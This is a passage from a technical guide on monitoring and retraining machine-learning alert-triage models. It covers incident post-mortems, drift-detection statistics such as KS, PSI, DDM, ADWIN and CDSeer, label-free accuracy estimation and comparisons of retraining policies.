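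Monitoring has larger gaps in newer services. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, people rather than monitors reported many of the incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found only 25.9 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents in these services, compared with 74.4 in other cloud services. The monitors also raised false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents they detected. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* found that lenient thresholds and low traffic in parts of the system delayed detection. Where only a few requests arrive, even a complete failure may not produce enough errors to trigger an alert.

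*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a single LLM agent system and found that people discovered about 70% of its silent failures by reading what it had sent them. Detecting a failure took roughly 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collected 36 public cases in which the measurement of an AI system had failed. In 19 of them, no alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Neither study is about alert triage, and the public cases were chosen for their documented harm, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere. But both studies support having people regularly read a sample of a system's output.

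### Two post-mortems

In July 2020 GitLab was moving Alertmanager, the notification program used with Prometheus, to new infrastructure. GitLab's *Alertmanager failing to send alerts* (2020) explains that the new copies couldn't find the template files they needed to write messages, so they sent nothing to PagerDuty or Slack. The new copies logged errors from 13 July, but nobody read the logs, and the old copies were still delivering alerts.

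On 29 July GitLab shut down the old copies, and its engineers stopped receiving alerts. Shortly after midnight on 4 August, an engineer starting an on-call shift noticed that the normally busy alerts channel had been silent for six days. Alerts were flowing again 84 minutes later. (GitLab gives the duration as 6 days, 16 hours and 41 minutes, but by its own timeline, the time from the shutdown to the repair was a day shorter.)

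GitLab had an automatic check that should have revealed such a failure. Alertmanager regularly sent a heartbeat to an outside service, which would raise the alarm if the heartbeat stopped. But the heartbeat didn't use the broken templates, so it kept arriving and gave what GitLab calls "false comfort". GitLab then added a second signal that stops when Alertmanager reports errors. GitLab's *AlertmanagerNotificationsFailing* describes another alert, which fires if four ordinary notifications fail within five minutes.

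The cause was a configuration error, with no model involved, and the engineer discovered it only because the channel was usually full of minor noise. If a suppression model had removed that noise, six quiet days might have seemed normal. Regular test alerts are therefore more important for a team that hides most of its alerts.

In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus cut off many callers to triple zero, the country's emergency number. During the 14-hour outage, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed, according to the news agency AAP. An early statement, apparently from Optus, in documents released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure said there had been no alarms and national call volumes had looked normal. The failure affected only some regions, so it could easily be missed in a national total.

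An independent review by the executive Kerry Schott later found that alerts had reached the operations centre but got "only cursory attention", as Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* reports. Optus and its contractor Nokia had attributed the alerts to the upgrade work. An Optus call centre also failed to escalate warnings from five people who couldn't get through. Lynch reports in *Schott review details chain of failures behind Optus September outage* that the review blamed at least ten mistakes, not a single technical fault.

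These accounts describe people explaining the alerts away and don't mention a triage model. But a model could make the same mistake if it had learned that alerts during an upgrade are usually harmless. Someone could have traced the five callers' complaints back to the alerts while the outage was still going on.

Monitoring software can also withhold alerts on purpose when it has a fault. In September 2025, several of Azure Monitor's machines partially failed, delaying the measurements its alert rules use. According to a Microsoft notice reposted in Graphisoft's *Azure Monitor experiencing delayed metrics and alerts* (2025), the service paused alert evaluation "to prevent false alerts". Customers may not get true alerts during such a pause either.

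No public post-mortem seems to attribute a missed alert to a learned triage model, though a longer search might find one. Many incident reports are public. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 of them from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. Its failure types include configuration errors, software bugs and exhausted resources, but not wrong triage decisions.

Post-mortems that don't mention suppressed alerts are weak evidence that triage models rarely hide important ones. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which classifies failures in systems that run LLMs, argues that silent failures are under-represented in post-mortems because most companies have no means of detecting them. Engineers can trace an incident to a triage model only if someone searches the suppressed alerts and finds the one that mattered. If nobody does, they will probably attribute the incident to a gap in monitoring,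 and may add a new alert that the same model can suppress.

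## Detecting drift before the labels arrive

An alert's confirmed label may take weeks to arrive, because someone first has to investigate the fault or read a sample of hidden alerts. Other signs of drift appear sooner. A team can check the model's inputs within minutes and its decisions within hours, and engineers usually start correcting visible mistakes within days. These early signs show only that something has changed, so the team must still find out whether the model now misses more faults.

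### Comparing new alerts with the training data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of numbers, such as the response times recorded with alerts in the training data and in the past week. For each value x, it calculates the share of each set that is at or below x. The result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

Suppose 60% of the old alerts had a response time of 500 milliseconds or less, but only 45% of the new ones do. If that is the largest gap at any response time, D is 0.15. The test checks whether chance could easily produce such a gap between two samples from the same source. At the 5% level, the gap is significant if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of alerts in each sample. That threshold is about 6 percentage points for samples of 1,000 alerts and 0.2 points for samples of a million.

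In a large service, the test therefore raises an alarm over changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring, where banks use such tests to check their models. If the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, the p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects the idea that nothing has changed.

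The KS test also needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit inputs such as the alert's source. The population stability index (PSI) works for these. Let q be a group's share of the training data and P its share now. The PSI adds up one term for each group:

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Suppose three monitoring tools used to produce 50%, 30% and 20% of a company's alerts, and now produce 40%, 30% and 30%. The first tool contributes 0.022, the second nothing and the third 0.041, for a PSI of 0.063. By the usual rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead.

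These limits are hard to justify because, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the PSI produced by chance alone depends on the number of groups and the sample size. With k groups and n new alerts, it averages roughly (k − 1)/n when nothing has changed. A service with 20 alert types and 100 alerts a week would have an average PSI of about 0.19, which is enough to trigger an alarm in a normal week. With 100,000 alerts, the average would be about 0.0002, and a limit of 0.1 would miss large changes.

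### A new fault that passes the PSI limit

If one alert type grows from 0.01% of all alerts to 0.5%, it adds only about 0.019 to the PSI, far below the limit of 0.1. In the invented service with 100,000 alerts a month, the type would rise from 10 alerts to 500. If all 500 were actionable and the model hid every one, its recall would fall from 95% to about 48%. The PSI would not pass the limit until the type reached about 1.9% of all alerts.

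The PSI is infinite if the type never occurred in the training data, because its share there, q, is zero. A team can enter a small share instead, but the result depends on the number it picks. With 0.01% the PSI is 0.019, and with 0.0001% it is 0.043. Counting new types separately is simpler, and so is tracking each type's growth on its own, which makes a fiftyfold increase obvious.

If a team tests 200 input features separately every day at the 5% level, it will get about 10 false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. It could divide the 5% by 200 and test each feature at the 0.025% level, which would produce about one false alarm every 20 days. But the stricter test would also miss more real changes, and it still wouldn't show which changes were harmful.

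### Changed inputs and worse decisions

A change in the inputs does not always make the model's decisions worse. The model may give the changed feature little weight, or the new values may lead to the same decision as the old ones. If processor load rises from 20% to 40% and the model treats anything below 80% as normal, every decision stays the same.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the link between feature drift and performance loss as weak. They illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. They added five data faults to twelve weeks of real records. In the sixth week, the software failed to attach profile data to a substantial share of the customer records, but fixing this would have improved the predictions very little. A change in how payment methods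 were coded harmed the predictions more.

The reverse also happens. After engineers raised the threshold of the "Disk nearly full" alert in the earlier example, the model received the same input for each alert as before, so comparing individual alerts with the training data would not reveal the change. The number of these alerts would probably fall, but it also falls when disks are emptier.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested this on artificial data streams. A detector that examined only the inputs found every shift in them but missed every case in which the inputs stayed the same and their meaning changed. A team that relies on input tests alone can therefore see no warnings on its dashboard even when its model has become useless.

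### McUDI: testing only the inputs that matter

McUDI, the drift detector that Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues built for operations models, tries to reduce false alarms by ignoring inputs that the model hardly uses. It has three steps:

1. It ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the predictions of a random forest.
2. It keeps those of above-average importance, about 7 of 19 for disk failures and 9 of 15 for failed computing jobs.
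3. It applies the KS test to the distribution of the remaining inputs and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 5%.

The researchers tested McUDI on the Backblaze disk records, split by week, and the Google cluster data, split by day. They counted a period as drift if the model's error rate differed significantly from its error rate in the previous period. The table compares McUDI with a KS test on all the inputs.

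| | Disks, KS | Disks, McUDI | Jobs, KS | McUDI, jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with drift that raised an alarm | 72% | 69% | 90% | 82% |
| Periods without drift that raised no alarm | 9% | 44% | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

(The paper calls the first measure specificity and the second sensitivity, the opposite of normal usage.)

A detector that raised an alarm in every period would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. McUDI scored slightly higher than that on the disk data and lower on the job data. On the job data, it raised an alarm in 82% of the periods with drift and 99% of those without, so an alarm was not evidence of drift. The number of individual inputs that had changed in each period wasn't linked to drift either.

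McUDI raises alarms without labels, and the team labels new data only after an alarm. This reduced the number of disk samples that needed labels by 6.5%, from about 4.01 million to 3.75 million, and the number of job samples by 8.9%. With McUDI, the models remained about as accurate as models retrained after every period, but retraining made little difference to accuracy. On the disk data, a model that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the others.

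### What the model's decisions show

A model's decisions are easy to record, and they are a more direct signal than its inputs because they already reflect how much weight the model gives each input. The most useful figure for a suppression model is the share of each service's alerts that it hides. When the database in the invented example became orders-db, the hidden share of the company's 50,000 monthly alerts rose by only 0.13 percentage points, but the hidden share of that database's alerts rose from zero to 100%.

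A team needs to know how much the share of alerts the model hides normally varies. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) uses statistical process control for label-free monitoring at American Express. Factories have long used this technique to separate ordinary variation from a real change. A common limit is three standard errors from the usual value. If the model normally hides 80% of a service's alerts and the service has 1,000 alerts a week, the upper limit is 83.8%. With 50 alerts a week, it is 97%, so the model could hide 48 of the 50 without triggering an alarm. Alerts also come in bursts, which makes the true variation larger than this calculation assumes, so the team should check the limits against past weeks.

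When only a few alerts are actionable, the suppression rate can't reveal that the model has started hiding them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 weekly alerts are actionable, and the model goes from showing all 20 to hiding them all. The suppression rate rises from 80% to 82%, which is within the limits.

Several other outputs deserve a regular look:

- The distribution of scores. For the renamed database, scores fell from 2.4% to 0.1% overnight. In the disk example, the scores would stay the same and reveal nothing.
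- The share of alerts with an unknown service name, type or template. A simple count of unfamiliar templates would have jumped after the Spark update described earlier, even for a team whose detector seemed to be working normally.
- The size of groups, which can change when somebody edits an alert template.
- The share of incidents that teams reassign, although a fall doesn't prove that routing has improved.

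### When a quiet service becomes suspicious

A service that stops sending alerts may be healthy, or the model may be hiding everything. How long the team should wait before checking depends on how often people normally receive alerts from that service. If these alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in t weeks at a rate of r a week is:

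P(no alerts) = e^(−r × t)

At two alerts a week, this chance falls to 5% after 1.5 weeks. Before it was renamed, the hypothetical database sent about 67 alerts a month, and people saw all of them, so a silence would become suspicious in less than a day and a half.

The 5% level is too lax for a company with many services. If 300 services each send an average of two alerts a week, about 15 of them will have been silent for at least 1.5 weeks on any given day by chance. At the 0.1% level there would be fewer than one, but the team would have to wait three and a half weeks before checking a service. Partial declines take longer to notice. A service that should have sent eight alerts in four weeks has a 10% chance of sending four or fewer, so a model that hid half the service's alerts would go unnoticed for a month or more.

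The team should count both the alerts that fired and the alerts that people received. If 15 fired and nobody received any, the problem is in the model or the notification system. If none fired, the service may be healthy or its monitor may be broken, and the team can inject a fault to find out which.

Renaming can defeat this check. If checkout-db becomes orders-db, operators could easily dismiss an alarm about checkout-db's silence because they know the name is no longer used. The software never reports orders-db as quiet because it has no alert history for that name.

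### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

Some researchers go further and use a model's scores to estimate how often it is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's accuracy on old data with labels. Suppose it is 95%.
2. Find the confidence level that 95% of those old examples exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
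3. Calculate the share of new, unlabelled examples with a confidence above 0.7. If it is 90%, the estimated accuracy is 90%.

On a range of image and text datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Suppose a company's disk alerts double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, and 1% used to need action. If the company has just installed more disks, about 20 of the 2,000 need action. If the extra 1,000 come from a failing batch of disks, more than 1,000 might need it. The alerts could look identical, so anyone making an estimate from the alerts alone has to assume one explanation.

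Accuracy is also the wrong target for a model that looks for rare alerts. If the scores are calibrated, a team can estimate recall directly, by adding up the scores:

estimated recall = sum of scores of shown alerts / sum of scores of all alerts

This estimate fails when the team needs it most. After the invented database is renamed, it sends 67 alerts a month, and the model scores each one at 0.1%. Those scores add up to 0.067, so the estimate includes less than a tenth of a missed alert a month from this database, while the model actually misses two. The model scores the alerts too low because it doesn't recognise the renamed database, and an estimate based on those scores is too low as well.

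*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), presents MOVAL, a tool that also estimates recall, precision and F1. The researchers criticise the usual practice of correcting all scores in the same way. A model trained on unbalanced data tends to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, and a uniform correction can widen the gap between them. MOVAL corrects each class separately. It reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, but the researchers tested it only on images. Correcting the scores for actionable alerts separately also requires enough labelled examples of those alerts.

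Another approach treats the model's most confident predictions as labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, a 2025 paper, uses this approach in a drift detector for models in wireless networks. It is risky for a suppression model, because if the model confidently hid real faults, the detector would treat those wrong predictions as correct labels.

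Leest and colleagues measured the effect of basing an estimate on the wrong explanation for the drift by comparing two methods of estimating their cancellation model's F1 score. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones, and assumes that each record still means the same thing. Optimal transport matches new records with old ones and carries the labels over, which assumes that only the way the data is recorded has changed.

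When customers really became less active, importance weighting's estimate of F1 was off by only 0.01 and optimal transport's by 0.41. When a data fault wrongly set the activity of half the customers to zero, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and optimal transport by 0.05. Assuming that F1 hadn't changed would have given an error of 0.09 in that case, less than importance weighting's.

The researchers then combined the two kinds of change in one test, which lowered the error in most of their experiments. The combined test requires the team to know which data faults have occurred. In the twelve-week example, the combined estimate still missed a sharp deterioration in the eighth week, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled, and the true labels arrived 37 days later.

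### Corrections by engineers

Engineers correct the model's decisions by changing severity levels, moving alerts between groups, sending incidents to other teams and sometimes retrieving a hidden alert. These corrections are the first signal that includes human judgement about particular decisions. A sudden rise in corrections is good evidence that the model has got worse at something people can see.

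The team should count upward and downward severity corrections separately. An engineer who raises an alert from minor to critical may have prevented a missed alert, while one who lowers it has only removed an annoyance. If engineers normally raise the severity of two alerts a week, the chance of eight or more such corrections in a week is about 0.1%, so a week with that many justifies an investigation even if the total number of corrections is unchanged.

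A fall in corrections is much harder to interpret. The model may have improved, or engineers may be too busy to correct it or no longer paying attention to its ratings. To tell these explanations apart, the team can ask engineers to judge a random sample of, say, 50 visible alerts each week, whether or not they would otherwise have corrected them. This sample excludes hidden alerts, so the team needs audit samples for those.

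### How DDM and ADWIN use confirmed labels

Once labels arrive, a team can measure errors directly. The best-known method for this is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which assumes that a model's error rate stays level or falls as long as the data don't change. It works as follows:

1. After each labelled alert, DDM updates the error rate p over the n alerts so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n).
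2. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. If p + s exceeds p_min + 2 × s_min, it issues a warning.
4. If p + s exceeds p_min + 3 × s_min, it reports drift and starts again.

Suppose a model has been wrong about 5% of 1,000 labelled alerts, which puts DDM's limit for drift at about 7.1%. If the true error rate then jumps to 10%, DDM needs about 400 more labels to report it, because p is the average error rate over all labelled alerts since the start. A longer good record delays the alarm further. After 10,000 alerts with the same 5% error rate, DDM would need about 960 more labels.

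ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by discarding old results. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.
2. As new results arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part in many different places.
3. It compares the average error in the two parts.
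4. If the averages differ by more than a limit, it reports drift and drops the older part. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

In ADWIN's basic form, the limit for a window of n results is:

limit = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new

Here, δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 results in each part and a risk of 5%, the error rate has to change by about 11 percentage points to be detected. With 10,000 in each part, a change of 4 points is enough. Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Common implementations use a tighter limit when errors are rare.

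ADWIN also doesn't run its test after every label. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines a version that tests after every 32 labels, so it detects a large, sudden change after about 23 labels on average. This delay hardly matters with thousands of labels an hour, but a team that labels 20 alerts a week could wait more than a week for the next test.

### Why the overall error rate is the wrong thing to watch

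Both methods usually track the error rate across all decisions. In the invented service, this rate rises by only 0.15 percentage points when recall falls from 95% to 80%. Even if people labelled every alert, it would take about 630,000 alerts, more than six months' worth, for three standard errors to shrink to that size.

Among actionable alerts alone, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. If the team tracks only these alerts, it needs about 64 of them to establish the change by the same standard, and the service has that many in four days. But some of them are hidden, and people have to find them first.

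*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) recommends tracking recall and specificity (the share of harmless alerts that the model classifies correctly) for another reason. The overall error rate can change just because actionable alerts become more common. Suppose a model misses 20% of actionable alerts and wrongly shows 5% of harmless ones. If the share of actionable alerts rises from 1% to 10%, the error rate rises from 5.15% to 6.5%, although the model classifies each kind of alert as accurately as before. With enough labels, DDM or ADWIN would report drift. In the paper's tests, a detector that tracked recall and specificity raised no extra false alarms in such cases.

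A short window may contain no actionable alerts. If 0.5% of alerts are actionable, the chance of finding none among 200 is 37%. Recall is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero, but some software displays it as 0% or 100%. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value, which at least makes it clear that recall hasn't been measured.

### Late and missing labels

Late labels postpone detection. In Oda's artificial streams, his own detector needed 1,300 examples to report a change in meaning when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 examples late. If confirmed labels take four weeks to arrive, a team should expect to learn about such a drift at least four weeks after it starts.

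DDM also raised false alarms in 80% of Oda's test runs in which nothing had changed, though his summary table lists a false-alarm rate of 65%. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. These were short, mostly synthetic tests in a preprint whose author was promoting a rival method, so the exact rates may not apply to alerts. Still, the results are a good reason to test a detector on a company's own past data before anyone has to respond to its alarms.

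The delay can also distort the results when some labels arrive sooner than others. A harmless alert may clear and get its label within minutes, whereas a real fault may take a week to investigate. The newest labels then come mostly from easy cases, and the model looks better than it is. Prati and de Faria suggest using the model's own calibrated probabilities in place of the missing labels until the true ones arrive. In their tests, this recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1. Like the confidence estimates, this method also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate.

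Missing labels are a worse problem than late ones. If operators label only the alerts they are shown, DDM can measure the share of those alerts that were needless, but it can never measure how many important alerts the model hid.

### CDSeer: a few labels and a second model

CDSeer tries to detect changes in meaning with very few labels. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed it with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It compares the live model with a second model, the inspector, which it keeps up to date with recent labels:

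1. Both models classify each new data point, and CDSeer records whether they disagree.
2. It groups the latest 1,000 points into clusters of similar ones and asks an expert to label one point from each cluster, about ten in all. The expert can choose a different point from the same cluster or skip some.
3. It keeps the 15 newest labels and spreads them to similar points among the 1,000.
4. It retrains the inspector on these partly guessed labels.
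5. A standard test, Page–Hinkley, raises an alarm when the two models start to disagree more often.

The researchers tested CDSeer on eight datasets, two of them to check that it works with neural networks. The table compares CDSeer with an older method called ECHO and a Page–Hinkley test that had every label, using two of the datasets most relevant to operations.

| Dataset and method | Precision | Recall | Points that needed a label |
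|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson routers, CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Ericsson routers, ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Ericsson routers, Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Google jobs, CDSeer | 17.6% | 35.7% | 0.8% |
| Google jobs, ECHO | 1.3% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Google jobs, Page–Hinkley | 69.2% | 53.8% | 100% |

On a month of router data, CDSeer requested labels 80 times, compared with 22,459 times for ECHO. The paper's headline figure, a 57.1% improvement in precision, is the percentage-point difference between 71.4% and 14.3%.

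There is less evidence that CDSeer finds the right changes. The router data contained only two drifts, both caused by equipment upgrades, so a recall of 100% means CDSeer found those two. On the Google jobs, about five out of six alarms were false, and CDSeer missed almost two-thirds of the drifts. Nobody knew when drift had occurred in that dataset, so Pham and colleagues treated the alarms from a Page–Hinkley test on the original model as the correct answers. The Google figures therefore measure how well CDSeer agreed with another detector.

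For a suppression model, CDSeer's method of choosing points to label could miss the actionable alerts. A thousand alerts from the invented service include about five actionable ones. CDSeer's usual clustering method needs at least ten similar points to form a cluster, so these five would be grouped with harmless alerts or left outside every cluster. If all ten alerts the expert labelled were harmless, the inspector model would classify every alert as harmless, and its predictions would match those of a live model that hid all 1,000. A team could reduce this risk by adding actionable alerts that it knows the live model hid to the labelled set.

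*Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) warns that late labels also weaken detectors that depend on a few recent labels. CDSeer's tests supplied each label as soon as the software requested it, which is realistic only if an expert can judge an alert on sight.

### A small monitoring set

None of these detectors is reliable enough to run alone, but a team that switches them all on will soon ignore them. A few alarms, each with one owner and an agreed first response, work better. The following set would suit a team with a suppression model.

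| Alarm | Fires when | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken input | A field that the model needs is blank, late or impossible | Data pipeline engineer | Show the affected alerts to people, repair the feed and run the model on them again |
| Unknown name or type | A service or alert type is missing from the training data, or a rare type grows tenfold | Owner of the triage model | Connect it to its old history, or show all its alerts until people have judged a few dozen |
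| Suppression jump | The share hidden for one service leaves its usual range | On-call lead for that service | Read 20 of its hidden alerts |
| Quiet service | People have received nothing for longer than the service's limit | On-call lead for that service | Check whether alerts fired, and inject a fault if none did |
| Upward corrections | Engineers raise severities or retrieve hidden alerts unusually often | Incident manager | Look for similar alerts that nobody corrected |
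| Confirmed misses | The audit sample contains more misses than chance would explain | Owner of the triage model | Stop hiding the alert types concerned, then decide whether to retrain |

KS tests and PSI values aren't in the table because, as alarms, they would go off too often in large services and would still miss a small new fault. They are useful on a dashboard, where someone already investigating an alarm can see which inputs changed.

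Before switching on an alarm, the team should run it on several months of past data to see how often it would have fired. If the owner can investigate two alarms a week and the test produces ten a week, the limit is too tight. The test should also include known changes, such as a renamed service, to check that at least one alarm fires. The alarm for unknown names would fire on the first alert from orders-db, before the model had hidden any more of that database's alerts.

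Drift alarms are also alerts, and most will turn out to be harmless. If they pass through the triage model, it may learn to hide them, so the monitoring software should send them directly to their owners.

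## Retraining the model and limiting what it may do

When a team confirms that its triage model has drifted, it usually retrains the model on newer data. Retraining can correct the drift, but it can also introduce new mistakes, and the old version keeps hiding alerts until the new one is ready. The team therefore has to test each new version and limit the harm that any version can do.

### Five ways to keep a model up to date

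Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, compared five policies for updating models that predict job failures at Google and Alibaba and disk failures at Backblaze. They trained each initial model on the first half of the data, then moved through the rest in steps of one day for Google, one week for Alibaba and one month for Backblaze.

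- A fixed model never changes after launch.
- Periodic retraining builds a new model after every period, using a window of recent data half as long as the whole dataset.
- Drift-triggered retraining does the same, but only when a detector reports drift. The researchers tried DDM and two other detectors, PERM and STEPD.
- A time-based ensemble trains a small model on each period and combines the small models' votes. One version, AWE, gives more weight to those that do well on the latest data.
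- Online learning adjusts a model bit by bit as new labelled cases arrive.

The table shows the AUC for random forests. The online version is an adaptive random forest.

| Policy | Google | Alibaba | Backblaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Periodic | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Triggered by DDM | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble (AWE) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Online | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

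Periodic retraining beat the fixed model on all three datasets, though only slightly on Google's. The size of the gain depended on the model and the data. For logistic regression, retraining raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.86 on the disk data, but only from 0.53 to 0.55 on the Alibaba data.

The ensemble did best on the Alibaba data. On the Google data, it did slightly worse than a random forest that nobody had updated. The ranges in the paper's text leave out this loss. Online learning did well only on the disk data. Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because the disk failure rate changes gradually, while the job failure rates jump from one period to the next.

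The policies also differ in cost and stability. These are the figures for the disk data:

| Policy | Retrainings | Training time | Prediction time | Variation in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.05 |
| Periodic | 17 | 102 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.03 |
| Triggered by DDM | 3 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.03 |
| Ensemble (AWE) | 17 | 98 minutes | 72 minutes | 0.04 |
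| Online | Continuous | 81 minutes | 29 hours | 0.03 |

(The variation is the standard deviation of the monthly AUC divided by its mean, so a lower figure means a steadier model.)

DDM matched periodic retraining here with 3 retrainings instead of 17. PERM did badly. It triggered only one retraining of the random forest, whose AUC was slightly below the fixed model's. PERM also needed more computing time than monthly retraining, because it builds 100 extra models per period to test for drift.

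Lyu and colleagues warn that slow predictions could rule out ensembles and online learning where data arrive quickly. The delay matters less for alerts. The online model took 29 hours to process roughly 20 million disk records, or about 5 milliseconds each, and a service with 100,000 alerts a month could easily wait 5 milliseconds per alert.

Periodic retraining on the Google data took about five hours on one processor core, which costs about $2.50 at the rental price the researchers assumed. (The paper's dollar estimates are 3,600 times too high because they apply an hourly price to each second.) Most of the expense of retraining is the work of labelling data and checking each new model.

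Retraining can make a model worse. On the disk data, periodic retraining of the random forest significantly lowered its AUC in the following month in 4 of 17 cases. Lyu and colleagues also tested a hypothetical policy that used the next month's results to keep a new model only if it would do better. This policy improved on the fixed model by 4.7% overall, compared with 3.8% for periodic retraining. For a neural network, however, it did worse than periodic retraining, because an update that hurts next month can still help later.

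These results support updating alert-triage models regularly, but every case in the study eventually had a label. A model that suppresses alerts removes some of its labels, and online learning depends on labels more than other update methods do. A model's scores could also drift away from the threshold while its AUC stayed the same.

### What drift-triggered retraining can miss

Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, studied detectors that look for unusual values in measurements, using 67 series of internet traffic from Yahoo and 17 series of Amazon server data. They retrained one of them, a neural network called LSTM-AE, either on a schedule (weekly for Yahoo, daily for Amazon) or only when a drift detector called FEDD reported a change. FEDD needs no labels. It compares properties of the recent data, such as their variance, with those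 of an earlier stretch. These are the results for retraining on a recent window of data:

| | Never retrained | Triggered by FEDD | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, precision | 38% | 45% | 46% |
| Yahoo, recall | 49% | 55% | 59% |
| Amazon, precision | 37% | 45% | 45% |
| Amazon, recall | 44% | 46% | 48% |

Drift-triggered retraining had nearly the same precision as periodic retraining but lower recall. An operator who switched to it would see about as many false alarms as before and might not notice the extra misses. The researchers suggest that FEDD, the drift detector, failed to detect some of the drift.

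In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) used the drift detector FEDD to decide when to retrain models at the Dutch bank ING. The models forecast how much processor capacity and memory eight machines would need. Compared with monthly retraining, this approach required 50% to 67% fewer retrainings. Accuracy improved for 7 of the 16 forecasts, stayed the same for 1 and fell for 8.

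Most forecasts changed little, but the memory forecast for one machine became 19.2% worse. That machine's data changed often, suddenly and briefly. After each alarm, FEDD pauses until it has collected enough new data, so it missed changes that closely followed earlier ones. The researchers are considering retraining on a schedule for series like this one and after drift alarms for the rest. They also waited until the end of the week to retrain after an alarm, partly because a data scientist has to check each new model before ING uses it.

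The choice of drift detector also affects how often a model is retrained. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy that different retraining policies used on the Google, Alibaba and Backblaze data. On the Alibaba data, a KS test on all the inputs found no drift, so the model was as outdated as one with no retraining planned. On the Google data, a KS test on only the most important inputs raised so many alarms that it used more energy than daily retraining.

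With a suitable detector, drift-triggered retraining saved up to 40% of the energy. But the researchers estimate the largest yearly saving at about a million joules, or 0.28 kilowatt-hours, which a 1,000-watt heater uses in 17 minutes. Saving energy is therefore a poor reason to retrain a small triage model less often.

Late labels make it harder to decide when to retrain. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly decides whether to update a model now or wait, allowing for late labels and the cost of an update. The program did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, but the tests used flight delays and electricity prices, where the right answer eventually becomes known for every case.

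*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds another option for when a detector reports drift but there are too few labels to retrain safely. The system warns people, monitors the model more closely, and retrains it if enough labels arrive while the detector still reports drift. With a suppression model, those labels won't arrive unless people review hidden alerts, so the warning should start that review.

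Because retraining takes few resources and missed alerts can do serious harm, a triage team should normally retrain on a schedule. It should retrain early if a drift alarm fires, but should not skip a scheduled retraining because no alarm has fired. None of these studies tested this approach on a model that hides alerts.

### All history or a recent window

A team also has to decide how far back the training data should go. In the energy study, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining on only recent data used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history, with little effect on AUC. AUC was 1% higher on the Alibaba data, the same on the disk data, and at most 1.5% lower on the Google data, which covered only 29 days.

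Whether a recent window of data or the full history works better can depend on the model. In the anomaly-detector study, a recent window raised LSTM-AE's F1 score on the Yahoo data from 0.37 to 0.46, while the full history raised it only to 0.42. For SR, a detector that breaks a series down into frequencies, the window lowered F1 from 0.25 to 0.19, possibly because shorter series contain less information about those frequencies.

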